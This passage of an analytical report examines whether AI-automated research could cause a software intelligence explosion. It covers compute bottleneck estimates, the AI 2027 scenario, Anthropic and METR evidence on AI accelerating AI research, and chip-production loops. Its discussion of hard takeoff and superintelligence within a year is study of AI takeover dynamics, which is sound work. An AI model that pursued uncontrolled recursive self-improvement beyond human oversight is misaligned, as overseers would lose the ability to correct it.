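Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling using a study of American manufacturing that put ρ for labour and machinery at about −0.4. In its view, a bottleneck that strong would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings of about 2 to 100.

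Those ceilings don't account for ideas getting harder to find. The table below shows how long a hundredfold gain in effective compute would take if β were 0.4 and unlimited AI labour arrived on the first day, compared with the recent trend, in which training compute also grows fivefold each year. These are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

| Case | If software now improves 3 times a year | If it improves 10 times a year |
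|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, with more chips each year | 20 months | 14 months |
| Fixed chips, ceiling of 5.7 | 26 months | 12 months |
| Fixed chips, ceiling of 32 | 4.5 months | 2 months |

With the lower ceiling, the extra labour would do little more than make up for the lack of new chips, and AI would advance at about its recent pace, whereas with the higher ceiling a hundredfold gain would take a few months. That gain would be enough to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude between partial and full automation in Davidson's earlier model, and it would count as a hard takeoff if it carried AI from human level to far beyond. The result therefore depends heavily on whether ρ is −0.2 or −0.4, and nobody has measured ρ for AI research anywhere near precisely enough to tell.

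### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly companies shift towards one input when the other becomes relatively more expensive. It is another way of expressing ρ:

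ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and growth accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

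Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research. They compare research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. In the first version, σ is 2.58, so staff and compute look like strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw FLOP. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The result reverses because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share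 of their budgets on such experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

The second result rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They define the number of frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so that number never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research.

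The first result is also less secure than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and a different way of pricing compute lowers it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Twenty-seven observations from four companies are too few to settle whether σ is above 1. But the two versions narrow the disagreement to whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest training runs, which researchers could test. If they do, AI researchers could make good use of the chips they have.

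### Forethought and Epoch AI

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. He sets aside the estimates from other industries partly because most of them come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also cover only a few years. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and ρ moves closer to 0. Fast AI researchers might complete such a reorganisation in days or weeks.

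The economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median estimate was a factor of 6. This is a guess from a small sample, but if it is even roughly right, better researchers would make progress much faster with the same number of chips.

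Davidson's main technical point is that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, not FLOP. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Both inputs to research therefore grow during an explosion, and the ceiling in the CES formula rises too. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the largest runs grew faster than the world's total stock of compute, which reduced the number of experiments near that size that the world's chips could support. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative.

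That reply is persuasive against the strictest version of the objection. It is weaker if much of the progress came from the larger runs, because the decade then doesn't show what happens when training compute stops growing. Davidson's claim that a ρ of −0.2 makes little difference early on is also optimistic, since in the table above a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32 times if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if it is −0.2.

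He also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, make every part of the software more efficient and learn more from small tests. Most of these improvements have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Companies could also choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will increase by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware.

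Ho puts the chance of a similar event, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, at about 15 percent. This is within Davidson's range, so the two disagree more about what drives progress than about the forecast. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He accepts that undiscovered innovations could greatly improve models at today's scale, but asks why researchers haven't already found them if they are easy to find. He doesn't rule out that millions of AIs doing research might find what people have missed. He also notes that compute may limit improvements in training data less than improvements in model design, in which case AI could improve itself by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

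In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls for experiments because past data can't separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the ablation studies with much larger models to see whether savings depend on scale. A company could also give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and compare their software progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly. The most useful experiments would need the chips of a leading developer, which has good commercial reasons not to use them for this or to publish the results.

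### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known scenario of a software explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Whitfill and Wu cite it as projecting that AI will reach superintelligence in 2027 by improving itself. It forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which is less than the 137 million that recent growth in chip sales implies.

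Nearly all of the scenario's rapid progress comes from software. In the forecast behind it, AI that can do all of a company's coding makes algorithmic progress about 5 times as fast, and AI that can do all of its research makes it 25 times as fast. Later systems raise the figure to 250 and then 2,000. With a fixed stock of chips and equal weights, even the lower CES ceiling of 5.7 would allow the first speed-up, and a ceiling of 32 would allow the second. Speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times would require ρ to be above about −0.13 and −0.09 respectively, unless more efficient algorithms also made experiments need much less compute.

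The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, assumes that labour and compute combine roughly as they do when ρ is 0, according to a METR researcher's note on AI's effect on productivity (Kwa, 2026). Under that assumption, extra compute always helps, but there is no limit to what extra labour can do. Because the scenario assumes a loose bottleneck, it illustrates one well but isn't evidence that the real bottleneck is loose.

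### More code is not the same as more progress

Evidence about the loop now comes from inside AI companies, above all Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent at most before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024.

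Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was 4 times, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that answer means. Taken literally, the answer means that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost its AI tools but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour.

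Such surveys can be unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and far more practice than those programmers had, but people still can't easily tell how long a task would have taken without AI.

Kwa tries to work out real research progress from the amount of code. He starts by assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work combine with equal weights, 8 times as much code raises a researcher's output by

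8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to about 2 times if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Some of the new code may be barely useful, such as a tool to display a project's tasks that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

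A researcher who produces 2.5 times as much doesn't make AI improve 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. The speed-up from AI's help alone is then

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7 times.

So 8 times as much code may have meant less than twice as much progress. Greenblatt's exponents are a rough judgement, but they also imply a higher threshold for an explosion. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute stays fixed, λ/β has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8 instead of 1.

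### What Claude can do in research

Claude has improved fastest at research with a clear target. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Engineers had probably already made Anthropic's real training software far more efficient than the test program, so the company can't expect gains that large there.

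In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Weak supervision produces worse results than training on correct answers, and Anthropic measured how much of that gap the agents closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is the kind of failure the compute objection predicts.

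Models remain weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had gone down an unproductive path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

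The work AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work, research can't go more than 10 times as fast, even if the other 90 percent takes no time. Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck if Claude keeps writing code faster than people can read it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and they tentatively estimate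 that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it.

If 80 percent of a doubling is due to AI, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's estimate based on the amount of code, although both depend on information from one company. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

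Whether the acceleration lasts matters more than its exact size. In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner (2026) recounts that Anthropic's earlier technical reports had suggested Mythos Preview was a single exceptional model that brought a one-time jump, which would not be a feedback loop. METR instead estimates that progress is continuing at a faster rate. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Zinner notes that METR is much less certain about the cause than about the trend.

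Anthropic's own judgements have moved in the same direction during 2026. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress. Later it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

By November, however, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Based on her reading of METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

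Mowshowitz calculates that this speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a serious warning, but it doesn't show how AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR found that compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration, but the acceleration may still have depended on it. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check whether the company's internal data would separate the acceleration from the growth in compute.

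A better test would be whether each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by more than the last one did, after allowing for growth in compute. A single doubling of the pace of research can't show this. Several years of such data would, but an explosion would leave much less time to collect them.

### Slower loops through chips

AI can also help produce more computing power, which would raise the ceiling on software research. In the CES formula, doubling K doubles the maximum of Y. A software explosion that stalled for lack of compute could therefore resume once new chips arrived. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who distinguished the three types of intelligence explosion, treat better chip technology and greater chip production as separate additions to the software loop.

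| What AI improves | Time before the improvement adds to AI research |
|---|---|
| Software | Hours to weeks for more efficient code, about three months for a new model |
| Chip design | One to two years at the recent pace, perhaps less than a year with much faster design |
| Chip production | About two years to upgrade a factory, four to five years to build an advanced one |

The figures for chip design are estimates based on how often new chips come out and how long they take to reach users. Nvidia has recently released its main AI chips one to two years apart. Even if AI cut the design time to almost nothing, factories would still take months to make the chips, and another three to six months usually pass between sale and use. A design error can add more months, because engineers have to fix it and the factory has to make the chip again.

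A new design also improves only the chips that companies have yet to make. Suppose the world's computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year, and a new design makes every chip sold that year twice as powerful at no extra cost. Computing power then grows 4-fold, to 1.6 times what it would have been. The gain approaches a doubling in later years as new chips replace old ones.

Chip production is slower still because it involves buildings, specialised machines and power supplies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that abundant AI labour speeds up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation much more than those that need slow or expensive experiments. AI could help to plan a factory, schedule its construction and find faults in its output, and robots might eventually do much of the building. But this loop could produce a hard takeoff on its own only if it shortened work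 that now takes years to a few weeks. SpaceXAI's 16 months for Colossus 2 was unusually quick, and the company only had to install chips that others had made.

The slower loops matter most if software improvement is large but limited. With a ceiling of 5.7, AI researchers might gain a few years' worth of software progress and then find that most new ideas need more experiments than the chips can run. Progress would then depend largely on how fast companies could add chips. Better designs might begin to help after about a year and new factories after several, unless AI systems from the first burst could build them much faster than people do.
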